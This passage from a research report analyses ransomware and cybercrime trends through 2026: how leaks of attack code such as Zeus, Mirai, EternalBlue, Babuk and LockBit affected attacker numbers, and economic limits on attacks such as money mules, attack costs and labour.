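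The sudden drop in the share of victims who paid also calls for caution, because payments that Chainalysis hasn't yet identified would make the latest share look too low. But it would take a very large number of missing payments to raise it from 28% back to near 64%.

### Victims and groups since 2024

Most ransomware groups now steal files as well as encrypting them, and threaten to publish the files on a website called a leak site. Security companies count the victims named there. The figures below come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and from Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026), which describes a later edition of the Check Point report.

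| Quarter | Victims named | Active groups | Share of ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| January–March 2025 | 2,285 | Not given | Not given |
| July–September 2025 | Not given | 85 | 57% |
| October–December 2025 | 2,416 | Not given | Not given |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

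Check Point Research counted 93 groups in its own summary of the second quarter of 2026, *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, so the counts are slightly uncertain. The third-quarter record is more certain, because the consumer website Comparitech also counted a record 2,627 victims (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

The number of victims more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was slightly below the level of early 2025, and then it rose by a third in a single quarter. The first rise is large enough to be a jump, but the two end points alone don't show whether it was sudden. The second was sudden, but it is too recent to tell whether it will last. September's 824 victims were well below August's 1,042, though still above the monthly average for the spring.

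Short-term changes in the number of groups are unreliable too. In May 2026, Check Point Research announced that two years of fragmentation had ended and that the business was consolidating around a few large groups. Two quarters later, the ten largest groups had their smallest share on record.

### Other explanations for the rise

Cryptocurrency is the most common alternative explanation, since it lets criminals collect large sums from strangers abroad. It was probably necessary, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Koven (2022), of Chainalysis, testified to the US Senate that ransomware dates from 1989 and that the first documented ransom in cryptocurrency came in 2013. Ransomware-as-a-service didn't become widespread until 2019. Koven argued that criminals had simply adapted to a new payment method, as they always do, but Chainalysis has a reason to prefer that view because its business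 depends on cryptocurrency.

The move to larger victims explains much of the growth in payments. A company that can't operate will pay hundreds of times what a private individual would. The JBS ransom alone was twice the total collected by all 71 of the older operations in Ransomwhere.

Data theft gave the attackers a second threat. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the group Cl0p stopped using encryption in early 2021. Cl0p bought an exploit for a widely used file-transfer product, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars, and stole data from more than 100 organisations at once. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of them paid. A similar campaign accounted for about 390, or one in six, of the victims named in early 2025, and it required no new attackers.

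The leak sites can also mislead. Groups use them to put pressure on victims, so a victim that pays quickly may never be listed. On Chainalysis's figures, the share of victims who refused to pay doubled from 36% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. If the sites named only those who refused, this would have doubled the number of names even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Claimed attacks actually rose by 50%. The sites do name some victims who later pay, so this calculation overstates the effect, but part of the recent growth may reflect more victims refusing to pay rather than more attacks. Groups can also invent victims or list old ones again.

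### What the operation against LockBit changed

Until early 2024, LockBit accounted for 20% to 30% of victims named on leak sites. Police from several countries then seized data, disrupted its servers and made several arrests in Operation Cronos. LockBit was back online within a week, much like a seized booter, but it didn't recover its position. It launched a new version in September 2025 and named 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, which put it in fourth place. It then shrank again and had dropped out of the top ten by the third quarter.

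The operation did lasting damage to LockBit, but the total number of ransomware victims more than doubled over the following year. Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which police disrupt a large service, its affiliates scatter, and the surviving services take them in. Affiliates can switch services because they have skills, contacts and sometimes networks they have already broken into. A booter's customer has none of these, and a third or more of the attacks could disappear for weeks when a few websites closed.

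Payments declined in 2024, and the operation may have contributed by making victims doubt that LockBit would keep its promises. But the share of victims who paid was already falling before the operation.

### New people or new names?

The number of ransomware groups more than doubled between early 2024 and late 2026, which appears to be a sign of new attackers. The security company Black Kite similarly found that more than one new group was appearing every week, as reported in *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (Palmer, 2026).

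A group with a new name can be run by experienced people, however. The clearest example is The Gentlemen, which appeared in 2025 and became the second-largest group by the third quarter of 2026. Its founder had been an affiliate of at least four other services and left the last of them, Qilin, in a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The group started with some 14,700 network devices it had already broken into. The man behind another recent group, Devman, had been an affiliate of Conti and of Black Basta, a later service.

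Group names also disappear quickly. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter of 2026, 51 had named no victims in the previous quarter, and 42 of those had never been seen before. The other 66 had been among the 91 groups active in the previous quarter, so about 25 had disappeared in three months. Some of the people behind those groups had probably started again under another name.

Analysts investigate successful groups, whose founders are unlikely to be beginners. Novices are more likely to be in the small groups. In the third quarter of 2026, the 107 groups outside the top ten named an average of about 13 victims each. There are also some signs of incompetence among small groups. Obscura, a small group in 2025, used software with a fault that destroyed any file larger than a gigabyte, so even victims who paid couldn't recover those files. Experienced extortionists try to avoid this,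 because victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore their files.

An influx of less capable attackers could also explain why claimed attacks rose 50% while total payments stayed roughly the same, as in the invented example. But the cause could equally be that victims had better backups, or that companies had learned that paying for silence doesn't work. The higher median payment is slight evidence against an influx, since we would expect beginners to settle for less.

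Ransomware-as-a-service therefore seems mainly to have reorganised people who were already criminals, while greatly increasing the harm each could do. It probably also brought in some newcomers, especially after 2024, but they needed the skill to break into a network or the money and connections to buy access. There seem to have been far fewer people willing to carry out ransomware attacks but just short of that requirement than teenagers who wanted to knock an opponent offline. AI models may also have contributed to the growth in small groups by 2026, but the counts of victims and groups can't show whether they did.

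## What happened after attack code leaked?

Criminals reused the code from every major leak, sometimes within days, but there is little evidence that any leak brought in a sudden wave of new attackers. Mirai comes closest, because one network of hijacked devices became dozens of rival networks within months of the code's release. The EternalBlue leak led to a huge burst of harm, mainly through two attacks, one that governments attribute to North Korea and one they attribute to Russia. The Zeus leak made little visible difference to the number of Zeus campaigns. The Babuk and LockBit leaks led to many new ransomware names, but nobody has counted how many of the people behind them were new.

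### Five leaks

In the history of attack tools, leaks are the closest thing to an experiment, because capable code became freely available on a known date and nobody could withdraw it.

| Leak | Date | What became free | Reported use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | May 2011 | Source code of a program that steals bank passwords | New descendants by August 2011 |
| Mirai | 30 September 2016 | Source code of a program that hijacks cameras and routers | Large rival networks by mid-October 2016 |
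| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | An exploit for Windows computers | Within about two weeks |
| Babuk | June and September 2021 | Ransomware for Windows and for company servers | Little until 2022 |
| LockBit | September 2022 | A builder, which produces customised ransomware | Almost immediately |

Only EternalBlue is an exploit. Zeus, Babuk and LockBit are payloads, so their users still needed a way to get them onto a victim's machine. Mirai could also break into devices itself, by guessing passwords that the owners had never changed. In the threshold model, a leaked payload helps people who can already break in or can pay someone else to do it.

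### Zeus

Zeus was a commercial product before it leaked. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton (2017) found a 2009 advertisement offering the program that makes customised copies for €3,500, though older and weaker versions were already free. On 10 May 2011, Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* reported that the full source code had reached underground forums, and predicted that criminals would develop it further. They did so within about three months. eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* described a new kit called Ice IX, on sale for $1,800, and an existing worm that apparently now included parts of Zeus.

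Several security firms expected the leak to increase attacks. *Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 11,000 configuration files, which tell infected computers what websites to target. The Dutch security company Fox-IT had intercepted the files between 2009 and early 2013. Each Zeus botnet, or network of infected computers, had its own encryption key, so the team used the keys to count botnets.

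About 48 new botnets appeared each month before the leak, and 33 each month after it. The number of websites under attack averaged about 600 a month and showed no lasting rise. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues concluded that something other than the price of software was limiting bank fraud. They suspected a shortage of people willing to receive and pass on stolen money.

This is fairly good evidence against a large jump in the use of Zeus itself, but it doesn't settle what happened to banking malware as a whole. Few of the files came from newer variants, so the count would have missed most criminals who took up Ice IX or Citadel, another Zeus descendant. Dell SecureWorks listed both, along with Zeus, among the botnets behind most of the banking malware activity it saw in 2013.

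The number of keys is also a poor measure of the number of people, because operators typically got a new key after a takedown, and about 60% of the keys were active for only one day. The number of active botnets was falling over the period, so the later average could be below the earlier one even if the leak slowed the decline.

Hutchings and Clayton found 65 posts about configuring Zeus in a collection of about 120 criminal forums. After the leak, one user wrote that many people must have tried the code by then. This user's own copy had infected a computer, but it never appeared on the control panel. Another user soon offered the same version ready to run for $250, including 1,000 infected computers, and $50 a month after the first month. At least some beginners found the free code too hard to set up, but it quickly became the basis of a cheap service that set it up for them.

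Newcomers probably contributed little to GameOver Zeus, the best-known descendant. Hutchings and Clayton trace it to the leaked code, version 2.0.8.9, but Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015) describes a group that had moved over from version 2.1.0.X and had worked together before that. The FBI believes that the original author of Zeus, who would have had little need for leaked code, controlled GameOver.

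### Mirai before and after its release

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. Its operators used the hijacked devices for denial-of-service attacks. On 21 September, they hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with an attack 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. Nine days later, Mirai's source code appeared on Hack Forums.

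Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months. Their main source was a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they monitored for incoming traffic. Mirai's probes contained a number that matched the address they were aimed at, which would almost never happen by chance. The team counted how many devices were sending such probes at the start of each hour:

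| Period | Infected devices active at once |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | About 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

The only spike in infections they report after the release came two months later, when some of the new operators added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers owned many of these routers, soon patched them, and infections fell again. So the spike depended on people with enough skill to improve the code, rather than on many novices running the published version.

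The network company Level 3, however, reported that the number of infected devices rose from 213,000 to 493,000 in about three weeks after the release, according to Bizety. SecurityWeek reports that Mirai's author had claimed as many as 380,000 devices and said the number was falling before he published the code. On these figures, the release reversed a decline and more than doubled infections.

The two counts may measure different things. Devices often change their internet addresses, so a running total of addresses can grow while the number of devices stays the same. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the largest number of devices active at once. Their hourly count avoids most of this problem, though it would have missed any variant whose author had rewritten the scanning code. The hourly count is probably the better guide, but Level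 3's figures leave open the possibility of a rise in October.

### One botnet becomes many

The number of botnets rose. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 copies of Mirai and traced the servers that controlled them. They found 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure. They estimated each botnet's size by counting how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up its servers' names. The original botnet was the largest until early October, when two newer ones overtook it.

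One of the newcomers attacked Dyn on 21 October. Dyn helped browsers find the addresses of websites, so the attack made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. This botnet had the highest peak in lookups of all 33, although the team saw no sign that its operators had developed the code further. Another botnet, whose operators kept adding new passwords, ranked only 19th. Someone could therefore run one of the largest botnets in the world on more or less copied code. This is the clearest sign in any of these leaks that a release gave people an ability they might not have had before. The operators still had to set up several servers and get them to work together, which a booter's customer could not have done.

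There were probably fewer than 33 operators. Many of the botnets attacked the same victims, which suggests that some shared an operator. But others were plainly rivals, since Mirai botnets attacked the control servers of more than a quarter of the groups the team identified from attack commands.

Some of these operators had probably hijacked devices before. An older program, BASHLITE, had already taken over similar devices by guessing passwords. When Mirai infected a device, it shut down BASHLITE and any competing copy of Mirai on it. If the hourly count is right, the newcomers mostly divided a limited supply of devices among themselves, and the total did not grow for long.

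We can't tell whether attacks increased after Mirai's code was released, because the security company Akamai began recording attack orders only three days earlier, on 27 September. It collected them by posing as an infected device. After removing duplicates, Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in five months, or about 100 a day. The booter Webstresser carried out more attacks than that five-month total in an average week, though Akamai saw only some of the Mirai botnets. The honeypots used in the booter studies can't supply the missing data, because they record attacks that bounce off other servers, and fewer than 3% of Mirai's attack commands used this method.

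Many of the victims ran game servers, much like the victims of booters. If some operators rented out their botnets, their customers may have outnumbered them many times over, but most of those customers could already have bought attacks elsewhere. The release probably increased the number of people running such botnets from one small group to perhaps a couple of dozen, but far more people bought attacks.

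### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in an old version of the software that Windows computers use to share files. The US National Security Agency had kept the exploit secret until the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, according to SC Magazine, but many owners hadn't installed it.

Criminals were among the first to use the exploit. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes a program that quietly used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. KnowBe4 reports that Proofpoint's researchers thought it had been running since 24 April, ten days after the leak, and that it might be larger than WannaCry. Within weeks, Cisco Talos found two more programs using the exploit, Uiwix and EternalRocks.

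WannaCry, a ransomware worm, struck on 12 May, and NotPetya followed in June. Together they hit tens of thousands of organisations in over 150 countries within two months, according to Oosthoek and colleagues. Neither had a fully working payment system, though NotPetya's makers may not have wanted one. The United States and Britain attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. North Korea and Russia had capable hackers long before the leak, so harm rose sharply while the number of attackers hardly changed.

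Use of the leaked code rose slowly after an initial burst in the spring of 2017. ESET (2018), a security company, reported that attempts to use it against ESET's customers fell to hundreds a day in the months after WannaCry, then began to climb in September 2017. By mid-April 2018 they had passed the highest peaks of 2017, according to Security Affairs' *Wannacry outbreak anniversary*. They reached another record in February and March 2019, so the rise lasted at least 18 months. The delay fits Collier and Clayton's view that criminals usually take a long time to make use of a new method.

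But the rise may have had little to do with new attackers. ESET thought part of it came from companies testing their own networks, according to Verdict. Worms also keep attacking when nobody controls them. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports more detections of WannaCry in the first half of 2019 than of all other ransomware families combined, two years after WannaCry's release.

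EternalBlue's fame also led people to blame it for attacks that did not use it. In May 2019, the New York Times reporter Nicole Perlroth linked it to a ransomware attack that froze thousands of city computers in Baltimore. According to Wikipedia, she later wrote that EternalBlue had not been responsible.

### Babuk and LockBit

Babuk was a ransomware group that shut down in 2021. Its builder leaked that June, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators*, and one of its developers leaked the source code in September. The most valuable part of the code attacked ESXi, software that companies use to run many virtual computers on one server, and few ransomware developers knew how to write programs for it.

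Other groups were slow to use the leaked Babuk code. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* found few signs of reuse through early 2022, apart from a short-lived imitation and some Windows versions, but identified ten families of ESXi ransomware based on Babuk from late 2022 and early 2023. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* describes another case, in which criminals modified the code and used it in several attacks.

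Several of the groups that used the leaked Babuk code were established extortionists. Ransom House had been stealing data since 2021 and later added encryption with a version of Babuk. Conti had struggled to get its own ESXi program to work in early 2021 and was using a new one by April 2022. SentinelOne thinks Conti may have taken code from the leak. If so, even a large organisation with paid staff could benefit from it. Groups with fewer resources were less likely to change the code much.

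The true number of families that drew on the leaked code could be higher or lower than ten. SentinelOne found them by searching for a distinctive line of text, so it would have missed groups that removed that line. On the other hand, SentinelOne thought that Babuk, Conti and a third group, REvil, might have hired the same developer, in which case some of the resemblance did not come from the leak.

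The LockBit builder was much easier to use than Babuk's source code. Users chose their settings, and the builder produced the ransomware and a matching program to unlock the files. The Record's *Experts fear LockBit spread after ransomware builder leaked* (2022) reported that several experts had confirmed the builder worked and that anyone could make ransomware with it.

Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes an attack that the company investigated immediately after the leak. The attackers used free software and called themselves the National Hazard Agency, a name nobody had heard before. They were clearly not beginners, because they moved through the victim's network much as the leading ransomware groups did.

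Kaspersky also examined 396 samples of LockBit, 312 of which came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*. Most of the settings were at or near the defaults, which Kaspersky attributed to haste or laziness, though inexperience could also explain it. In 77 samples the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, so other criminals had probably made them. Other criminals could have made more of the samples, because those who left the note unchanged would look like LockBit. But one group can produce many samples, so these figures don't show how many groups there were.

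LockBit's affiliates already kept up to 80% of each ransom, so the leak mainly let them keep the rest and work without having to get along with the developers. It would have mattered more to people who could break into a network but whom no ransomware service would accept, and there is no estimate of how many there were. Attackers adopted Babuk's code gradually and began using LockBit's quickly, but neither SentinelOne nor Kaspersky compared the number of ransomware groups before and after the leaks. Their data therefore can't show whether either leak caused a jump in attackers.

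### How leaked code wears out

Some computer owners left the flaw that EternalBlue exploits unpatched for years. In 2019, an internet scan found more than 21,000 computers on Amazon's network without the patch, and Amazon ranked only seventh among organisations with unpatched machines.

Zeus, Babuk and LockBit don't depend on a software flaw, so no patch can stop them. Defenders can update security software to recognise a payload, but anyone with the source code can alter the payload until the software no longer detects it. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned Zeus from almost half a million computers in one month of 2010, but Zeus was still in wide use three years later.

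The return of a famous malware name is weak evidence that anyone is still using the old code. In early 2025, people on criminal forums and messaging channels began to talk about "Babuk Locker 2.0". Allender and Sirokova (2025) linked the talk to two actors called Skywave and Bjorka, who claimed responsibility for major attacks. Other forum users accused the two of being scammers.

Mirai's original method quickly became less effective in some places. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices at Telefónica Colombia, the worst affected internet provider, fell by more than 98%, probably because the company took action. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reported that a security ratings firm found 34,062 infected addresses in the third quarter of 2017, compared with 184,258 in an earlier count.

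Yet Mirai's descendants were still active nine years after the release. By 2023, researchers had sorted more than 21,000 samples into 116 branches, according to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* notes that Mirai-based attacks were the third most common type of network-layer denial-of-service attack recorded by the internet company Cloudflare in early 2025. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) reports that the number of servers controlling botnets grew by 24% in the second half of 2025. It attributes much of the growth to Mirai's variants, although the count includes other botnets.

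Mirai has lasted partly because cheap devices rarely get updates and partly because developers keep adding exploits for newer flaws. The release gave others a good starting point, but keeping the code useful took further skilled work.

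## What limits attacks once tools are cheap?

Cheap tools remove only one obstacle to an attack. A thief with a free exploit still has to choose victims worth the effort, keep servers running, turn stolen data into money and risk arrest. These limits probably help explain why the broadest counts of cybercrime show no jumps that coincide with the release of new tools, though the counts are too crude to rule out such jumps in actual crime.

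### Long-run totals

The best general count comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Interviewers ask a sample of people aged 16 and over what crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months, including crimes they never reported. Since October 2015 they have also asked about fraud and "computer misuse", which mostly means viruses and break-ins to people's accounts or personal data. The ONS, the British statistics office, published the latest results in October 2026.

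| Survey year | Computer misuse incidents | Fraud incidents |
|---|---|---|
| To March 2017 | 1.8 million | 3.4 million |
| To March 2020 | About 850,000 | About 3.6 million |
| To March 2022 (by telephone) | 1.6 million | 4.5 million |
| To March 2024 | About 1 million | 3.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 692,000 | 4.2 million |
| To June 2026 | 817,000 | 4.5 million |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that ONS reported. Over the whole period, computer misuse fell by more than half while fraud rose by about a third.

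Computer misuse came closest to a jump in 2022, but the rise is hard to interpret. During the pandemic, ONS stopped interviewing people at home and instead telephoned people who had taken part before. After adjusting for the change of method, it estimated that computer misuse had risen by 89% in two years and that hacking had more than doubled. It attributed part of the rise to an increase in large data breaches. After a single theft of a company's customer database, thousands of people may tell an interviewer that somebody hacked their data. By 2025 computer misuse was below its pre-pandemic level, so whatever caused the rise did not last.

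Computer misuse most recently rose by 23%, in the year to June 2026. Hacking accounted for all of the increase, while other incidents stayed at a little under 130,000. The total was still lower than in the year to March 2024.

The survey would have missed the effects of most commodity hacking tools. It began covering computer misuse after Metasploit, Blackhole and the first booters had appeared. EternalBlue leaked two weeks after the end of the first full survey year, and computer misuse declined over the next few years. A sudden rise would also look gradual, because interviews are spread over a year and each covers the previous 12 months. The latest figures therefore cover crimes from July 2024 to May 2026.

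The survey also leaves out businesses, children under 16 and students in halls of residence, so it misses the companies that pay the largest ransoms and many of the gamers whom booter customers attack. In a separate government survey, 19% of businesses had been victims of cybercrime in 2025–26, about the same as the 20% a year earlier. But ransomware groups name only a few thousand victims worldwide each quarter, so the number of victims could double without visibly changing that percentage.

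Police figures can suggest that hacking is rising when survey estimates show it falling. In the year to March 2025, the survey's estimate of computer misuse fell by 32%, while reports to the national reporting service rose by 36%, according to ONS.

American totals have risen more steadily. The FBI's complaint centre received 288,000 complaints in 2015 and more than a million in 2025, with a sharp increase during the pandemic, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints grew by 17% in 2025 and that fraud caused $17.7 billion of that year's losses.

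Very little of this is the kind of hacking that exploit kits or leaked code make easier. Security Point Break (2026) reports just over 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025 and reproduces an FBI chart in which they make up 39% of complaints about technical threats such as malware and data breaches. That implies about 9,000 complaints about technical threats, or less than 1% of all complaints. That number could have tripled without much changing the FBI's headline figure. The $32.3 million that victims reported losing to ransomware is far too low, because many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs.

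Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and several colleagues estimated the cost of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019. In 2019, they found that about half of all property crime was online and that many patterns had changed little. Collier and Clayton similarly wrote in 2022 that cybercrime had largely stabilised at around half of all crime committed for gain. Over that decade, Mirai and EternalBlue leaked and the booter trade grew. Because ordinary theft was falling, a stable share doesn't mean a stable number of crimes, but it is evidence against the idea that each new tool caused a lasting surge in crime.

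### A bank theft from start to finish

In *Silicon den* (2021), Anderson, Clayton and colleagues analyse cybercrime as if it were a start-up business. Their framework has six parts: what makes a crime possible, the barriers to entry, how the crime scales up, the bottlenecks, why defenders are weak, and the point at which the crime stops growing. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, they add that criminals can't raise money from investors as other start-ups do, so they have to pay for growth out of their profits.

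Theft from online bank accounts is a good test case because earlier research covers most of its stages. In a typical scheme described in *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (Van Wegberg, 2020), a hacked website infects a visitor's computer with a program that waits for them to log in to their bank. The program takes over the account and transfers money to "money mules", people who let criminals use their bank accounts. The mules then withdraw it from cash machines.

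**Preconditions.** The scheme became possible when large numbers of people started banking online from computers that criminals could infect, an opportunity that no attack tool created.

To get started, a thief has to obtain a suitable program and get it working. The sale of Zeus made this easier, and its leak made it easier still.

Better tools greatly help attackers reach more victims. An exploit kit can infect thousands of website visitors with hardly more work than a few dozen, and software can take over accounts without a person operating it.

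**Bottlenecks.** Mules don't scale in the same way. Somebody has to recruit each one, and a mule may keep the money or lose their account when the bank becomes suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang can get into 1,000 accounts a month but has only 20 mules, each able to collect five transfers before a bank stops them. The number of thefts it can complete is then

completed thefts = the smaller of (accounts taken over, transfers mules can collect)

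which is 100. A tool that doubles the number of accounts to 2,000 adds nothing, while another 20 mules would double the gang's income. Multiplying attackers, attempts and success rates, as risk models usually do, overestimates the effect of a better tool when there is a bottleneck of this kind, unless the success rate falls to reflect it.

Many computers are poorly defended because their owners, who are best placed to keep them up to date, often don't bear the cost of failing to do so. In the year to March 2025, banks and other companies fully reimbursed victims in 85% of the bank and credit account frauds that caused a loss. This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers, but they can't patch their customers' computers, so they tend to defend the later stages of the scheme, where the bottleneck already is.

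Saturation can limit attacks, because once existing gangs are using all the available money mules, a new gang has to compete for them. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suspected that this was why no extra wave of Zeus botnets appeared after Zeus's source code leaked.

### Can criminals buy what they lack?

A gang short of mules, or of anything else, might pay a specialist. If every stage of a crime were for sale, a newcomer with money would need no skill or contacts. Van Wegberg calls this commoditisation and sets a demanding standard for it. Offers must be identical except for price, and the buyer must be able to complete the purchase without further discussion with the seller. Booters meet this standard, as do services that install a customer's program on a set number of infected computers. Access to a particular company's network doesn't, because no two networks are alike and the buyer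 has to find out what this one is worth.

In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues matched listings from eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017 with the stages of common cybercrimes. They found products for most stages, but often with little choice and few sales. They estimated that cybercrime products brought in at least $15 million over the period. That minimum is less than the $25 million that the ring behind Angler reportedly made.

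Services for turning stolen goods into money had the most listings and the highest revenue. This fits the idea that cashing out is a bottleneck, since criminals were willing to pay for help with it, but it also shows that paying could ease the bottleneck. The study can't show by how much, because it covers only anonymous marketplaces. It leaves out private deals and forums such as the Russian market that Allodi joined, where many of the more capable criminals did business.

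Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, point out that cybercrime customers have to find an honest seller among many swindlers, pay an often high price, make the product work and then cash out. Marketplaces tried to reduce the risk of fraud with customer reviews like those on eBay. But criminals who need a long-term partner often can't rely on a rating, and some of the people they need aren't technical. Lusthaus (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, includes managers, street criminals and protectors in the cybercrime workforce alongside programmers.

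### Somebody has to keep the servers running

According to Collier and colleagues, cybercrime has reached a very large scale only where someone runs shared equipment and rents it out. The customers need no technical skill, but the provider has a lot of routine work. Booter operators have to keep finding new servers to bounce attacks off. Other providers maintain networks of hijacked machines or run hosting companies that ignore complaints. They all have to fix faults, keep accounts and answer customers' questions.

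Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and read posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that running a booter was tedious and much like an ordinary job in computer administration, except that it was illegal. People who had joined for excitement or status burned out, and some shut their services down. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how often, or how many operators left because of boredom rather than low pay or fear of the police.

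The number of attackers who use a service can therefore depend on a few people who maintain it and aren't hackers themselves. A booter may let thousands of teenagers launch attacks, but they all lose that ability if the person who maintains its servers leaves for a better job. Leaked code avoids this weakness because each user has a copy, but each user must then maintain it.

Better software could take over much of this work, as it has in legitimate companies. That might keep booter services open for longer and attract more competitors, but it would bring in extra customers only if some people who wanted to launch attacks had not yet found a booter.

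### Many possible attacks don't pay

The Crime Survey's 817,000 incidents of computer misuse took place in a population of about 49 million people aged 16 and over, or fewer than two incidents for every 100 people. People often describe security as a contest that favours the attacker, who needs to find only one weak point while the defender has to protect everything, but nearly everyone would be a victim if that advantage were all that mattered.

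Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains the gap by looking at the cost of attacking large numbers of people. A thief who already knows that a certain person uses their dog's name as a password can steal from them easily. A thief who doesn't know has to find out the names of a great many dogs, most of which will open nothing. An attack on a whole population is worthwhile only if it makes money on average:

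average profit per person = (chance of success × value of a success) − cost of trying

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 has an account that can be opened with the name of their dog, and that each such account is worth $1,000 to a thief. Targeting a random person would then be worth 10 cents to the thief on average.

| | At $1 per person | At 5 cents per person |
|---|---|---|
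| People researched | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Accounts opened | 100 | 100 |
| Income | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | Loses $900,000 | Makes $50,000 |

The same 100 people are vulnerable in both cases, but in the first case, nobody who wants to make money will attack them. Florêncio and Herley argue that many insecure habits are safe in practice for this reason.

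The table also shows how a gradual fall in costs could cause a jump in attack volume. If the cost of research fell slowly from $1 to 11 cents, there would still be no profit and probably very few attacks. At 9 cents the attack would become profitable, and anyone who could carry it out would have a reason to begin. Established criminals could produce the entire increase. Steadily improving tools may therefore have little effect for years and then make a new crime worthwhile fairly quickly. Defenders would react, though, and the easiest accounts would soon be empty.

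This argument applies to people who attack strangers in bulk for money. A jealous former partner has only one target and may already know personal details such as the name of the victim's dog. The argument also doesn't cover governments or teenagers looking for amusement, who don't need to make a profit. Criminals can also misjudge what an attack is worth. Collier and colleagues mention that exaggerated estimates of cybercrime may attract people who expect profits that don't exist.

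### The credentials nobody used

The 2016 theft of customer data from Uber appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026), Sanabria, a security analyst, writes that two criminals hired a programmer to test which of a large collection of leaked passwords opened private areas of GitHub, a website where companies store their software. The programmer's script found more than 100,000 working sets of credentials. The two men ranked the organisations these belonged to by website popularity and started with Uber, near the top. They used only one other set before their arrest.

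If this is right, the attackers had far more vulnerable targets than they could attack. At one working day per break-in, two people would need 50,000 days each, or about 137 years without a day off, to try them all. Sanabria concludes that there were too many easy targets and too few attackers. Labour was scarce, so a tool that supplied it could have multiplied the number of victims without new attackers or new flaws.

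The figure of 100,000 needs some caution because Sanabria cites no document for it. The two men pleaded guilty in 2019 in a case involving two companies, Uber and the training website Lynda.com, which is consistent with the claim that they used only two sets of credentials. Their pleas don't establish how many of the other credentials would have worked.

The number of unused credentials also doesn't prove that labour was the main limit. The two men had sorted the list with the most promising targets first. The lower entries probably included small firms and abandoned projects with nothing to steal, to which Florêncio and Herley's argument would apply. Passwords also expire or change. The attackers may have thought that one large payment was enough, or that each further extortion attempt would increase the risk of arrest.

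These explanations lead to different predictions. If labour was the limit, cheaper labour should produce many more victims among medium-sized companies, which are worth attacking but are never an attacker's first choice. If most of the credentials were worthless, cheaper labour should make little difference. The truth is probably in between. Even if only 1% of the 100,000 were worth a day's work, that would be about 1,000 companies, 500 times the number the two men attacked.

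### What a better tool leaves in place

Attack tools mainly reduce the skill and labour needed to find a way in and repeat the attack. They help much less with what comes afterwards. Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied the website of a gift voucher company in April 2020 and bought Google advertisements so that his version appeared above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. When police arrested him, they found details of 12,000 payment cards and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 between them.

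He had spread the money across that many accounts, at an average of about £1,600 each, to avoid attention. A better hacking tool might have brought him more card numbers, but he would then have needed more accounts to launder the money. Attack tools don't remove this limit, but other technology has made laundering easier. Collier and Clayton note that beginners now routinely launder money through cryptocurrency, which would once have taken considerable technical knowledge.

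Ransomware got around another limit on attacks, the need to find someone who wants to buy a company's stolen files. An extortionist sells them back to the company, which always wants them. Collier and Clayton regard the move from extorting individuals to extorting companies as the main new development in cybercrime in recent years, and they stress that it was a change in business organisation more than in technology. New tools may matter most when they arrive with a new way to collect money.

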